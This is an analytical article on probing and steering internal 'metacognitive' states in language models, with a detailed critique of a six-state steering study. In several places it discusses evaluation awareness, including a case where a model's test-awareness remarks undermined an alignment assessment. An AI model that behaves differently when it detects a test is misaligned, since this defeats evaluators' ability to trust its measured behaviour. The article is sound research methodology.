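# Whether internal metacognitive states in language models can be steered independently of one another

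## What are metacognitive states in a language model, and how are they read and changed?

A metacognitive state of a language model is an internal variable that concerns the model's own situation or processing and affects how it answers. It might track whether someone is testing the model, how likely its answer is to be right, or how much reasoning a task needs. Researchers read these states from the numbers a model computes as it runs, and they can raise or lower a state by adding to those numbers. It is less clear whether changing one state leaves the others unchanged.

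In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) gave Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B the same school maths problem under two framings. The problem asked how many pets a boy has in total if he keeps snakes, cats, parrots and dogs. One prompt described it as a benchmark question whose answer would be scored for correctness, and the other as a casual question from a friend. The model gave the right total, 19, both times. Under the scored framing, it wrote labelled steps and formal equations and used 1,109 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Under the casual framing, it wrote "we'll" and "let's" and used 1,934 tokens.

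The arithmetic was the same under both framings, so the difference in the responses could have several causes inside the model. The model may carry a signal that marks a prompt as a test. The scored framing may also have changed the model's confidence or effort, or worked as a request for a stricter format. Any of these would alter the text, so we can't tell from the text which of them did. The difference in length is also not a stable sign of test-taking. Averaged over all the prompt pairs, Qwen3-30B-A3B wrote 0.78 times as many tokens under the scored framing as under the casual one, three other Qwen3 models wrote about the same amount under both, and Meta's Llama-4-Scout wrote 1.55 times as many.

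### Four states

Psychologists use "metacognition" to mean thinking about one's own thinking. They usually divide it into monitoring, such as a student judging that she has not yet learned a chapter, and control, such as her deciding to reread it. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025) apply the term to language models in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, where it means the capacity to monitor one's own processes in order to report on and regulate them.

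Li, Bai and colleagues call these states "functional" because they identify a state by what it does. A state varies with how a prompt is framed, it can be detected in the model's activations, and changing it changes the model's answer in at least some cases. They state that they draw no conclusion about subjective experience. They compare the states to neuromodulators such as serotonin, which alter how a brain works in general and carry no information about a particular task.

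Four states matter most here, the first of which is **evaluation awareness**, a model's internal or stated distinction between a test and real use. For example, a model may remark in its reasoning that the scenario looks like an exam. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model made such remarks too often for the results to be reliable.

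**Confidence** is the model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. If the model answers "19" and adds "90% sure", the 90% is its stated confidence. The probability it assigns to the token "19" is another measure. Li, Bai and colleagues study a related state, "self-assessed capability", by telling the model either that it is a mathematical expert or that it is a small model that often makes mistakes. A model can rate its capability highly and still have low confidence in a particular answer.

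**Effort** is how much reasoning the model spends on a task, usually measured by the length of its answer or the number of steps. On a problem about seashells, Qwen3-14B used 222 tokens when the prompt asked for an immediate answer and 711 when it asked for step-by-step reasoning, and gave the correct answer, 16, in both cases. The six-state study puts the terse answer at the positive end of its scale, so raising "computational effort" in that study means less work. Effort is also easily confounded with confidence. On another problem, Qwen3-30B-A3B used 2,292 tokens under the expert framing and 810 under the small-model framing, so a prompt about ability changed the usual measure of effort.

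**Intentionality** has two meanings in this literature, and results about one don't bear directly on the other. Li, Bai and colleagues use it for the difference between keeping strictly to the task and exploring freely. When asked a multiple-choice question about a Martian meteorite, the largest model in their study answered only "E" under the strict framing and wrote a long essay under the open one. In studies of introspection, intentionality is whether the model treats an output as one it meant to produce. For example, a researcher might insert a word into the model's answer and then ask whether the model intended to write it.

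### Reading a state from activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. For every token the model keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream. It starts as a code for the token itself; each layer reads the list, computes something and adds the result back:

$$h^{(\ell+1)} = h^{(\ell)} + f_\ell\big(h^{(\ell)}\big)$$

Here $h^{(\ell)}$ is the list at layer $\ell$, also called the activation, and $f_\ell$ is what that layer contributes, which may also depend on earlier tokens. Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized model from Meta, has 32 layers and a list of 4,096 entries at each one. We can picture each activation as an arrow in 4,096-dimensional space.

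A probe is a simple classifier that tries to read a state from this arrow. The common choice is logistic regression:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h + b)}}$$

The probe multiplies each entry of $h$ by a weight, adds up the products and a constant $b$, and converts the sum into a probability, such as the probability that the prompt had the "scored" framing. Li, Bai and colleagues wrote 200 prompt pairs for each state and recorded the activation at the last token of every prompt. They trained one probe per layer on 80% of the examples and tested it on the rest. Half the prompts had each framing, so guessing would score 50%. The trained weights $w$ also form an arrow, and researchers take its direction as the direction of the state.

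A second method needs no training. It averages the activations from prompts with the state and subtracts the average from prompts without it:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i^{+} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i^{-}$$

Heidari and colleagues did this with only 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, they told the model in one prompt that it was talking to a real user and in the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They then scored new prompts by projection, $s = h\cdot \hat v$, where $\hat v$ is $v$ scaled to length 1 and a high score means "real user". At the best layer of each of six models, the score separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.7. AUROC is the chance that the score correctly orders a random pair with one prompt of each kind, and guessing gives 0.5.

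Difference of means and logistic regression can find different directions in the same data. The difference of means includes everything that changed on average between the two sets of prompts, including wording, while logistic regression looks for the weights that best separate the sets. Both methods assume that a state corresponds to a straight direction in activation space. That often works, but in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) report that steering along such a direction had no clear effect in some models, including phi-4-mini-instruct. They could not tell whether those models represent the concept non-linearly or whether the method had failed to find the direction.

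### Steering and its strength

Steering adds an arrow to the residual stream while the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Suppose the activation has three entries, $h = (2, -1, 4)$, and the state's direction is $v = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$, which has length 1. With $\alpha = 1$, the new activation is $(2.6, -1, 4.8)$, and the projection on $v$ rises from 4.4 to 5.4. A negative $\alpha$ would lower it. Each layer adds to the stream without overwriting it, so the added vector carries through to the output, as *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) explains. The layers in between also respond to the added vector. Their responses are hard to predict and are one way that steering one state could change another.

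The number $\alpha$ can only be interpreted relative to the length of $h$. The three-entry activation has a length of about 4.6, so $\alpha = 1$ is a push of 22%. Real activations can be far longer. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which steers a model that handles images and text towards fear, reports average lengths of roughly 244 to 391 at the three layers it considers. A unit arrow with $\alpha = 1$ would shift those activations by less than half of one percent. That shift would also be small compared with the natural difference between frightening and neutral scenes, which had a length of 33 to 59. This matters for the six-state study, which uses a unit arrow with $\alpha = \pm 1$.

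Length also varies within a model. *Angular Steering* (2025) found that it grew exponentially with depth in every model tested, since each layer piles its output on top of the last. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, therefore reports a relative strength,

$$\eta = \frac{\lVert \alpha v\rVert}{r_\ell},$$

the length of the added arrow divided by $r_\ell$, the average length of unsteered activations at that layer. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) goes a step further and scales each push to the length of the very activation that it modifies.

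Comparing models without accounting for the length of their activations can produce a false finding. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, steered Qwen3 models towards concepts such as "Paris". With raw coefficients and a fixed layer, bigger models seemed easier to steer. But the steering vector's length ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 of the activation's length across models, so each model was steered at a different relative strength. Once the researchers used relative strengths and chose the layer and strength on separate data, they found no significant trend with size, though their interval still included a moderate one.

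Relative strength is a better unit, but equal values of $\eta$ do not necessarily have equal effects, as Wu and colleagues caution. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports an example from a 2-billion-parameter model in which activations had a length of about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24. The steering force for a given coefficient was proportional to activation length, and the same set of coefficients made the model's output incoherent when applied at layer 24.

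The response to steering is not a straight line either. Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B yes-or-no questions about its character and steered it towards various personas. Within a moderate range the log-odds of the persona's answer rose in proportion to $\alpha$, so the probability followed an S-curve:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a\,\alpha + b$$

Steering that adds 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but one of 98% only to 99.3%. A state already near its ceiling can therefore seem unchanged even when it is steered as strongly as the others. This pattern breaks down beyond moderate steering strengths, and in experiments by Heidari and colleagues, Qwen3-32B returned empty responses at some combinations of layer and strength.

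### Probe scores, self-reports and behaviour

A readout is any measure of a state. A **probe score** is the most direct of the three kinds in use, but it can measure the wrong thing. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe in the usual way to tell benchmark questions from ordinary chat, then rewrote ordinary user requests in benchmark formats such as multiple choice. The probe labelled 94.5% of the rewritten requests as evaluation. When she retrained it on data that mixed format and purpose, this error fell to 7.2%. The retrained probe may have learned to recognise her four sources of prompts, since the test prompts came from the same sources, but the first result shows that a high-scoring probe need not track awareness of a test.

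A probe can also read information that the model never uses to produce its answer. When a researcher steers along $v$ and then reads the projection on $v$ at the same layer, the score must rise, as it did from 4.4 to 5.4 above. It would rise even if the model's later layers ignored $v$.

A **self-report** is a model's answer to a question about its own state, such as "90% sure". Self-reports can miss states that are present. When Li, Xiong and colleagues gave models labeled examples of their own activation patterns, the models could then report or control only a small subset of their activations. A self-report can also change for the wrong reason. For example, a steering vector might make the model more likely to mention exams without changing anything else about how it handles the question.

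Evaluation awareness can also be measured from a model's unprompted remarks. Heidari and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.4, grade answers from 0 (no sign of evaluation awareness) to 3 (strategic adaptation to the test). At least 93.9% of each model's answers got a 0, and the correlation between these grades and the probe scores stayed below 0.19 at every layer of every model. Having so few grades above 0 makes a correlation hard to detect, so this is weak evidence that the two measures are unrelated. Steering along the probe's direction did raise the average grade, by 0.2 to 1.5 points depending on the model.

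Behaviour, such as accuracy, length, tone and refusals, is the readout that testers ultimately care about, but one feature can reflect several states. Li, Bai and colleagues count a longer answer as a sign of high self-assessed capability and a shorter one as a sign of their effort state, so a change in length alone moves both scores. Behavioural tests also miss effects on tasks they do not cover. Raj chose steering strengths meant to keep losses on three standard benchmarks within three percentage points, then tested the steered models on a fourth, GSM8K, which contains school maths problems. Accuracy fell by 10.24 points on average, although the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 conditions.

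A tester might lower a model's evaluation awareness to see how it behaves in ordinary use. If this also changes the model's confidence or effort, its answers might differ from its ordinary ones for a reason unrelated to the test. To check for this, the tester needs a cross-steering matrix, a table made by steering each state in turn and recording the readouts of all the others.

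## What result would show that two states are independent?

Researchers who call two states independent may mean that probes can read the states separately, that their directions are perpendicular, that steering one leaves the readouts of the other unchanged, or that each can take any value while the other stays fixed. Evidence for one of these claims need not support the others, but studies often don't distinguish between them. Li, Bai and colleagues, for example, report accurate probes, nearly perpendicular directions and a test in which they added all six steering vectors at once. They conclude that the six states are "genuinely independent causal variables".

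### What each claim needs

Separate decoding is the easiest claim to support. It requires a probe for each state that works on new prompts, and prompts in which the states vary separately. If every prompt meant to make a model confident also asks for a short answer, a confidence probe could succeed by detecting the request for brevity. To prevent this, a researcher can write prompts for all four combinations of high and low confidence with high and low effort, and check that the confidence probe works equally well at both levels of effort. Li, Bai and colleagues varied one framing at a time, so the accuracy of their probes shows that each framing can be detected, but not whether the probe for one state also responds to the framing for another.

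Even a probe that passes this check may read something the model never uses. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes pairs of directions in which one separates the model's inputs, the other changes its outputs, and neither affects the other.

A researcher can check whether two directions are at right angles by computing the angle between them, without steering anything. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives the usual reason for checking, which is that if the directions are not at right angles, steering along one also changes the other feature. But right angles are not enough to show independence, because *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found that directions at right angles can still affect each other under intervention.

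Testing the third claim requires an experiment in which the researcher steers one state, measures the other in later layers or in behaviour, and compares the result with an unsteered run and a random-direction control. A probe at the steered layer can't test this claim, because adding a vector at right angles to the probe's direction necessarily leaves its score unchanged, whatever happens in the rest of the model.

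To test the fourth claim, the researcher has to steer both states at once, at several strengths and in both directions. The model should be able to be very confident whether it is doing little work or a lot. Li, Bai and colleagues compared all six vectors on with all six off, which covers two of the 64 possible on-off combinations.

### The cross-steering matrix

A small matrix with invented numbers illustrates the third claim. The two states are confidence, read from the percentage the model states, and effort, read from the number of reasoning steps it writes. A positive push on effort is a push toward more work. The researcher runs the same prompts three times and records both readouts each time.

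| | Stated confidence | Reasoning steps |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 70% | 12 |
| Confidence vector added | 80% | 12 |
| Effort vector added | 70% | 16 |

Confidence is measured in percentage points and effort in steps, so the researcher divides each change by the standard deviation of that readout across the unsteered prompts. Suppose the standard deviation is 10 points for confidence and 4 steps for effort. The confidence vector then has the row (+1.0, 0), and the effort vector has the row (0, +1.0). The next table compares this result with two others the experiment might have produced. Each cell gives the change in stated confidence, then the change in steps.

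| Vector added | Separate states | One shared factor | One-way influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | +1.0, 0 | +1.0, +1.0 | +1.0, −0.5 |
| Effort | 0, +1.0 | +1.0, +1.0 | 0, +1.0 |

If the states are independent, only the diagonal cells differ from zero. If both vectors increase the same internal variable, the rows are proportional but not necessarily identical. For example, rows of (1.0, 0.5) and (2.0, 1.0) are consistent with a single variable, because the effort vector may increase it twice as much.

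If low confidence caused more effort, we would see one-way influence. A student who is unsure of an answer checks it again, so making her surer reduces the checking. Telling her to check twice adds work but, in this invented case, makes her no surer. Confidence affects effort here, but the two are still distinct variables. If they were the same variable, the effort vector could not have added steps without also changing stated confidence. This argument depends on the zero in the bottom row, so the researcher must know that stated confidence can change. The top row shows that it can, at least under the confidence vector.

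One-way influence also shows why the third and fourth claims differ. If the effects of the two vectors simply add up, then pushing confidence by $s_c$ and effort by $s_e$ changes the readouts by

$$\Delta_{\text{conf}} = s_c, \qquad \Delta_{\text{effort}} = -0.5\,s_c + s_e$$

To raise confidence by 1 and keep effort fixed, the researcher sets $s_c = 1$ and $s_e = 0.5$, so that the second push cancels the first one's effect on effort. The third claim is false in this case because steering confidence alone changes effort, but the researcher can still reach any combination of the two. With one shared factor, both readouts change by $s_c + s_e$, so no choice of strengths can separate them. Two vectors might also each change only its own target when used alone and still interfere when combined, since effects add up only over a limited range.

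*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) reports a matrix of this kind for ordinary concepts in two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The researchers steered with features from sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler parts, and used probes to measure how steering each concept changed the log-odds of every concept. Steering a concept raised its own log-odds, as expected, but also had significant effects on unrelated concepts. This pattern stayed much the same when the researchers varied how strongly the concepts were correlated in the training data. Large effects on the diagonal of the matrix are therefore not evidence that the other cells are near zero.

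Each row of a matrix also depends on the vector used for steering, and that vector may not match the state it is named after. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that successful steering identifies a "control handle" but does not show that the model uses a variable for that concept. In tests on two models and five traits, *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) found that vectors with clearly different directions produced equivalent behaviour. To draw conclusions about confidence itself, a researcher should therefore build the confidence vector in more than one way and check that the row stays the same.

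### Dissociations in patients with brain damage

Neuropsychologists have long faced a similar problem, with brain damage in place of steering. In a single dissociation, a patient does badly on one task and normally on another. This is weak evidence that the tasks use separate systems, because the task the patient does badly on may just be harder. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of a person with a damaged knee who can walk but not run. Both activities use the knee, but running puts more strain on it.

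A double dissociation adds a second patient with the opposite pattern. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) describes a famous pair. After surgery on both temporal lobes, a patient known as HM could repeat six digits in order but could not commit new events to long-term memory. The dominant theory of the 1960s held that memories reached long-term memory through short-term memory, so it could explain HM's case as the loss of only the last stage. Elizabeth Warrington then described a patient, KF, who could recall only the first of two digits yet learned new material normally. If short-term memory were the only way into long-term memory, KF should have been unable to learn new material normally. His case moved opinion towards models in which information can reach long-term memory by another route.

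Shallice later showed that the usual definition of a double dissociation is too loose. As Davies recounts, Shallice's *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure* (1988) distinguishes two patterns. In the looser one, patient A does better on task I than on task II, and patient B does the reverse. In the stricter one, which compares the patients with each other, patient A does better than patient B on task I and worse on task II.

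Steering studies often use the looser definition, in which one vector affects readout A more than readout B, and another affects B more than A. This compares cells along a row of the cross-steering matrix. The result depends on the units of each readout, so counting effort in tokens instead of steps could reverse it. Comparisons down a column do not have this problem, because both cells use the same readout.

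### How one variable can look like two

Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, argue that a single process can mimic both single and double dissociations. This can happen when two measures respond to the same variable at different rates. In the following invented example, a single variable $p$ inside the model determines both stated confidence and effort. As $p$ increases, confidence rises quickly and then levels off, while effort hardly changes at first and then climbs.

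| Value of $p$ | Change in confidence | Change in effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| 2 | +1.1 | +0.6 |
| 3 | +1.2 | +2.0 |

Suppose the "confidence vector" raises $p$ to 1 and the "effort vector" raises it to 3. The first moves confidence more than effort (0.8 against 0.1), and the second moves effort more than confidence (2.0 against 1.2). This is a double dissociation in the looser sense, even though both vectors change only $p$. A researcher who tested only the first vector would find a single dissociation, because that vector has a clear effect on confidence and almost none on effort.

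The columns show that the effort vector moved both readouts more than the confidence vector did, so the stricter pattern is absent. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* proves that one variable can never produce the stricter pattern if both measures rise with it. If the first measure rises between two conditions while the second falls, the variable must have both increased and decreased, which is impossible.

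The proof assumes that both measures respond in the same direction, which is doubtful for confidence and effort. If the model represented only how difficult a problem seems, raising that perceived difficulty would lower stated confidence and add steps. One vector that raised perceived difficulty and another that lowered it would then also produce the stricter pattern, even though both changed the same state.

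Even the clean diagonal result can come from a single variable. This could happen if setting the variable to +1 raises stated confidence from 70% to 80% and leaves the answer at 12 steps, while setting it to −1 leaves confidence at 70% and raises the steps to 16. If the confidence vector then raises the variable from 0 to +1 and the effort vector lowers it from 0 to −1, the researcher gets exactly the numbers in the first table. Adding both vectors at once would distinguish the two explanations. Separate states would give 80% confidence and 16 steps, but a single variable would stay at 0 and give 70% and 12. Reversing the confidence vector would also help. With separate states, confidence should fall and the steps should stay the same, but with a single variable the steps should rise.

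Dunn and Kirsner's solution is to look for a **reversed association**, a non-monotonic relation in which two measures move together across some conditions and in opposite directions across others. The crossed experiment provides one if the states are separate. Both readouts rise between no steering (70%, 12 steps) and both vectors together (80%, 16 steps), but between the confidence vector alone (80%, 12 steps) and the effort vector alone (70%, 16 steps), one falls and the other rises. A single variable cannot produce both patterns if each readout only ever rises or only ever falls with it, regardless of the rate or direction of change.

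State-trace analysis extends this idea to any number of conditions. It plots one readout against the other, with one point per condition. *In Search of the Factors Behind Naive Sentence Judgments* explains that if a single variable is responsible, all the points must lie on one curve. If both readouts are monotonic, that curve must keep rising or keep falling. The four points of the crossed experiment form the corners of a rectangle, so no such curve passes through them all. The points in the one-variable table lie on a rising curve. Steering at several strengths would reveal this shared curve, because the effort vector at a third of its push on $p$ would land on the same point as the confidence vector. According to *Evidence for a multidimensional account of cognitive and affective theory of mind*, many well-known dissociations in psychology disappeared under this analysis because they had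 depended on assuming that measures respond linearly to the underlying variable.

A reversed association supports a narrower conclusion than Dunn and Kirsner believed. They held that it appears only when the underlying processes are functionally independent. Kadlec and van Rooij (2003), in *Beyond Existence*, give a counterexample with two processes, $p_1$ and $p_2$, in which the first completely determines the second:

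$$p_2 = -p_1^2, \qquad t_1 = p_1 + p_2 = p_1 - p_1^2$$

Performance on the first task, $t_1$, rises from 0 to 0.25 as $p_1$ goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0 as $p_1$ reaches 1. If performance on a second task follows $p_1$, both tasks improve until $p_1$ reaches 0.5, after which the first gets worse while the second keeps improving. Yet neither of the two processes can vary without the other. Kadlec and van Rooij show that a reversed association rules out all such cases only if both tasks and the link between the processes are monotonic in the same direction. Steering can also rule them out, if a researcher can change the second process directly and show that the first stays the same.

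The argument also fails if a readout is not monotonic. Strong steering makes this likely because it can cause a model to return empty responses, as Qwen3-32B did, and such a model also stops producing reasoning steps. Effort might then rise with steering strength and later fall sharply, while a probe score for confidence keeps rising. The graph would bend back on itself even if both readouts reflected one variable.

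### Double dissociations without separate modules

A further difficulty is that damage to two parts of a network can impair different abilities even when both abilities use both parts. Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, studied a network that reads words aloud via their meaning. For every word, one set of connections produces a rough version of the meaning and a second, looping set refines it. Davies reports that removing 20% of the first set severely impaired the reading of abstract words but largely spared concrete ones, while removing 70% of the looping set impaired concrete words more than abstract ones. Concrete words have more features of meaning in this network, so the looping connections can help more with reading them.

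The network has two distinct sets of connections, but neither is a module for abstract words or for concrete words. A neuropsychologist who saw only the test scores might conclude from the double dissociation that it has one module for each, and would be right that there are two parts but wrong about what they do. Similarly, a diagonal matrix for confidence and effort in a language model might come from two variables that each affect both states, with one mattering more for stated percentages and the other for length.

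Malharin and colleagues looked for the effect in a simpler network with no intermediate layer. They trained ten versions on 80 words, made ten copies of each and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. After damage to the connections from spelling to meaning, most of the 100 copies did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. Damage to a single set of connections therefore produced both patterns. Their criterion was lenient, because they counted a copy as selectively impaired if it merely did worse on one kind of word than on the other.

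Juola and Plunkett (2000) argue in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* that chance differences between damaged networks can be enough to produce a double dissociation. They describe the apparent double dissociations in their single-mechanism network as the two tails of a bell curve. In a later experiment reported by Davies, Plunkett and Bandelow (2006) made 13,720 random lesions in a network that forms plurals and past tenses. On the strictest criterion, 126 damaged networks kept regular verbs and lost irregular ones, and one did the opposite. Comparing that one with any of the 126 would have shown a textbook double dissociation. A researcher who tries many layers and steering strengths and reports the two vectors with the cleanest split also risks mistaking chance differences for independence.

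Davies replies that these networks refute only a rule of logic that neuropsychologists never relied on. A double dissociation does not prove that there are separate modules, in his view, but it can make them the best available explanation. He puts the point in terms of probabilities, where $T_2$ is the theory with two routes, $T_1$ the theory with one and $D$ the double dissociation:

$$\frac{P(T_2 \mid D)}{P(T_1 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid T_2)}{P(D \mid T_1)} \times \frac{P(T_2)}{P(T_1)}$$

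The evidence favours two routes if they would produce $D$ more often than one route would. From the 13,720 lesions, Davies derives a value of about 1.3 in a million for $P(D \mid T_1)$. This value is not enough on its own, because the comparison also needs $P(D \mid T_2)$, and he can only describe the experiment that would estimate it. The lopsided count of 126 to 1 is also informative, because two separate routes should produce a more even balance. Steering researchers could make this comparison more easily than neuropsychologists, by building some small networks with one known variable and others with two, then running the same matrix on both kinds.

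The cognitive scientist Nick Chater denies that double dissociation is a reliable general method for uncovering cognitive structure. He would judge each case on its merits, together with other evidence, so he allows that even a single dissociation can be important evidence. For example, some patients read familiar words well but fail on invented ones, a pattern that several network models of reading do not easily reproduce.

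### What a strong test requires

A strong test has to match the strengths of the two vectors. Equal relative strengths do not guarantee equal effects, so it is better to adjust each vector until it moves its own readout by the same amount, such as one standard deviation, and then repeat the experiment at several strengths above and below that point. In the one-variable example, this would have shown that the apparent double dissociation was not real, because both vectors would have produced the same curve.

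Showing that two states are independent requires at least two readouts, each measured under every intervention, including both steering vectors together and each vector reversed. *How to discover modules in mind and brain* (Henson, 2011) shows that no pattern of effects on a single measure can rule out a single module, even if the effect of one factor reverses when the other changes. A study that records only accuracy under two steering vectors therefore can't show that the vectors act on different states.

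Henson adds that it is hard to tell where a difference arises when one module feeds another. If a researcher steers at layer 10 and the readouts separate at layer 30, the difference may have arisen anywhere in between. *Parasite Features* notes that a model may have mechanisms that normally offset the interaction between two directions, so a measured effect of zero can hide an influence. It therefore helps to read each state at several layers after the steered one. A claim that an effect is zero also requires enough data to detect a small effect, and scales on which scores are not already near the minimum or maximum.

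Finally, the readouts must not share components. *Separate Modifiability, Mental Modules, and the Use of Pure and Composite Measures* (Sternberg, 2001) distinguishes pure measures, which reflect one process, from composite measures, which combine several. In the six-state study, the scores for self-assessed capability and effort both depend on answer length, in opposite directions. A vector that only lengthened answers would therefore raise the capability score and lower the effort score, and a vector that only shortened them would do the reverse. The matrix would then contain a double dissociation, even in Shallice's stricter sense, although only answer length had changed. To avoid this, a researcher could measure capability by asking the model for its chance of success before it answers, and effort by counting the steps it then writes.

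## Did the study of six states show that they can be controlled separately?

The experiments that Li, Bai and colleagues published in May 2026 don't show that the six metacognitive states can be controlled separately. Whenever the researchers steered one state, they reported only that state's score, so we don't know what happened to the other five. They claim that the states are independent causal variables and "can be controlled in parallel", but their experiments show only that probes can detect how a prompt frames a question, and that adding vectors to a model's activations sometimes changes how it writes.

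### The framings and the scores

For each state, the researchers wrote a positive and a negative framing and placed each before the same questions, which gave 200 pairs of prompts. The questions for audience expertise and intentionality came from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and those for the other states came from GSM8K. The researchers measured each state in a model's answers by counting features of the text and combining the counts into a score.

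| State | Positive framing | Negative framing | Raises the score | Lowers the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation awareness | The answer will be scored | A friend is asking casually | LaTeX, section headers, a boxed or labelled final answer | Contractions |
| Self-assessed capability | You are a mathematical expert | You are a small, error-prone model | Length, headers, step markers, LaTeX, words like "clearly" | Hedges like "maybe" |
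| Perceived risk | Errors have consequences | This is only practice | Length, headers, disclaimers, words like "carefully" | |
| Computational effort | Answer immediately | Show all your reasoning | Brevity | Step markers, LaTeX |
| Audience expertise | Explain to a PhD researcher | Explain to a 5-year-old | Technical terms, long words | Analogies, simplifying phrases |
| Intentionality | Give only a precise answer | Explore the topic creatively | A direct answer at the start, brevity | Exploratory phrases |

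LaTeX is a code for typesetting mathematics, and step markers are labels such as "Step 1". The score of an answer $r$ is a weighted sum,

$$s(r) = \sum_i w_i^{+}\min(\phi_i(r),1) - \sum_j w_j^{-}\min(\phi_j(r),1),$$

where each $\phi$ is the scaled count of one feature. The cap at 1 stops any single feature from dominating. The researchers tuned the weights by hand and chose the features after looking at how models answered under the framings. A high score therefore means that an answer resembles the ones that the positive framing tends to produce. For effort, that is a terse answer.

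The framings changed the models' behaviour in different ways. Qwen3-30B-A3B used 69% fewer tokens when told to answer immediately than when told to show its reasoning, and 43% more when told it was an expert than when told it was error-prone. In Qwen3-235B-A22B, the largest model, the positive framing raised all six scores. The scores followed the framings less reliably in smaller models. In Qwen3-14B, the scored framing lowered the evaluation score by 0.21 and the safety-critical framing lowered the risk score by 0.29. If even an explicit instruction moves a score the wrong way, it is hard to interpret a steering vector's effect on that score.

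### What the probes detected

Li, Bai and colleagues trained their probes on the maths and exam prompts, then applied them without retraining to SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions on subjects such as history and sport. Each cell below gives the percentage accuracy of the best layer's probe, first on the original kind of prompt and then on SimpleQA. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Evaluation | Capability | Risk | Effort | Audience | Intentionality |
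|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 71, 56 | 68, 53 | 66, 75 | 68, 69 | 55, 69 | 50, 84 |
| Qwen3-14B | 86, 97 | 80, 97 | 88, 81 | 88, 88 | 83, 100 | 85, 100 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100, 78 | 100, 81 | 100, 50 | 100, 72 | 99, 100 | 100, 100 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 100, 75 | 100, 75 | 100, 75 | 100, 100 | 100, 75 | 100, 50 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 71, 50 | 71, 75 | 100, 25 | 86, 75 | 43, 50 | 71, 50 |

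Average accuracy on the original prompts rises from 63% in the smallest Qwen model to 85% at 14B and almost 100% at 30B. The researchers describe this as a phase transition with scale, but note that size alone is not enough, since Llama-4-Scout has 109 billion parameters and averages 74%.

The results for the two largest models probably come from very few prompts. With 400 prompts per state and a fifth held out, each probe should have been tested on 80 prompts, and the accuracies of the three smaller Qwen models are consistent with that. But in the layer-by-layer tables for Qwen3-235B-A22B and Llama-4-Scout, every accuracy is a multiple of one seventh (0.14, 0.29, 0.43 and so on). This suggests, though the researchers don't say so, that they tested those probes on only seven prompts. A perfect score on seven prompts is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 59% (exact 95% interval). Llama-4's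 typical 71% would be five out of seven, which coin flips would match or beat 23% of the time at a single layer, and the researchers took the best of 48 layers.

The SimpleQA values for these two models are also all multiples of a quarter, which suggests there were four test prompts. The researchers report an average transfer accuracy of 81% for the Qwen family, but this excludes the 235B model. Including it lowers the average to 79%.

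The researchers used transfer to test whether the probe directions are shortcuts tied to the training tasks, like a small add-on that improves a model at one kind of problem and does nothing elsewhere. If this "adapter hypothesis" were right, a probe that had learned only the format of maths problems should fail on questions about awards and elections. At 14B, the probes averaged 94% on SimpleQA, so the hypothesis looks wrong for that model. The probe for perceived risk at 30B was an exception, falling from 100% to 50%.

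But the transfer test reused the framing sentences, so a probe that responds to the words "scored for correctness" would work on any question that follows them, even if the model had no state of evaluation awareness. To rule this out, the researchers would need to describe the same situation in different words. This explanation is plausible because Devbunova's probe for evaluation responded mostly to format.

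The wording explanation may also account for the 14B probes doing better on SimpleQA than on the prompts they were trained for, a result that Li, Bai and colleagues count in their favour. The framing comes before the question, and the probe reads the last token. SimpleQA questions are short, so the framing is nearer to that token and may have a stronger effect there. This would fit the odd result for intentionality in the smallest model, where the probe did no better than guessing on long multiple-choice questions but reached 84% on short factual ones.

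In the 30B model, the effort probe was already perfect after the first of 48 layers, where the model has done little more than combine the words of the prompt. Li, Bai and colleagues first interpret this as a "low-level" metacognitive state that the model encodes immediately, but later suggest that early layers encode surface features of the task and that metacognitive variables appear deeper in the network. By that later criterion, the probe's early success gives little reason to think that effort is a metacognitive state, although they consider it the easiest state to steer.

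### Steering one state at a time

To steer a state, the researchers took the weights of its most accurate probe, scaled them to length 1, multiplied them by a coefficient $\alpha$ and added the result to the residual stream at that probe's layer. They tested this on held-out GSM8K questions, with $\alpha = -1$ to suppress the state, $\alpha = +1$ to enhance it and $\alpha = 0$ as a baseline. The table gives the score at $+1$ minus the score at $-1$, so a positive number means steering moved the score in the intended direction.

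| Model | Evaluation | Capability | Risk | Effort | Audience | Intentionality | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +0.06 | +0.14 | +0.02 | +0.27 | 0.00 | +0.08 | 200 |
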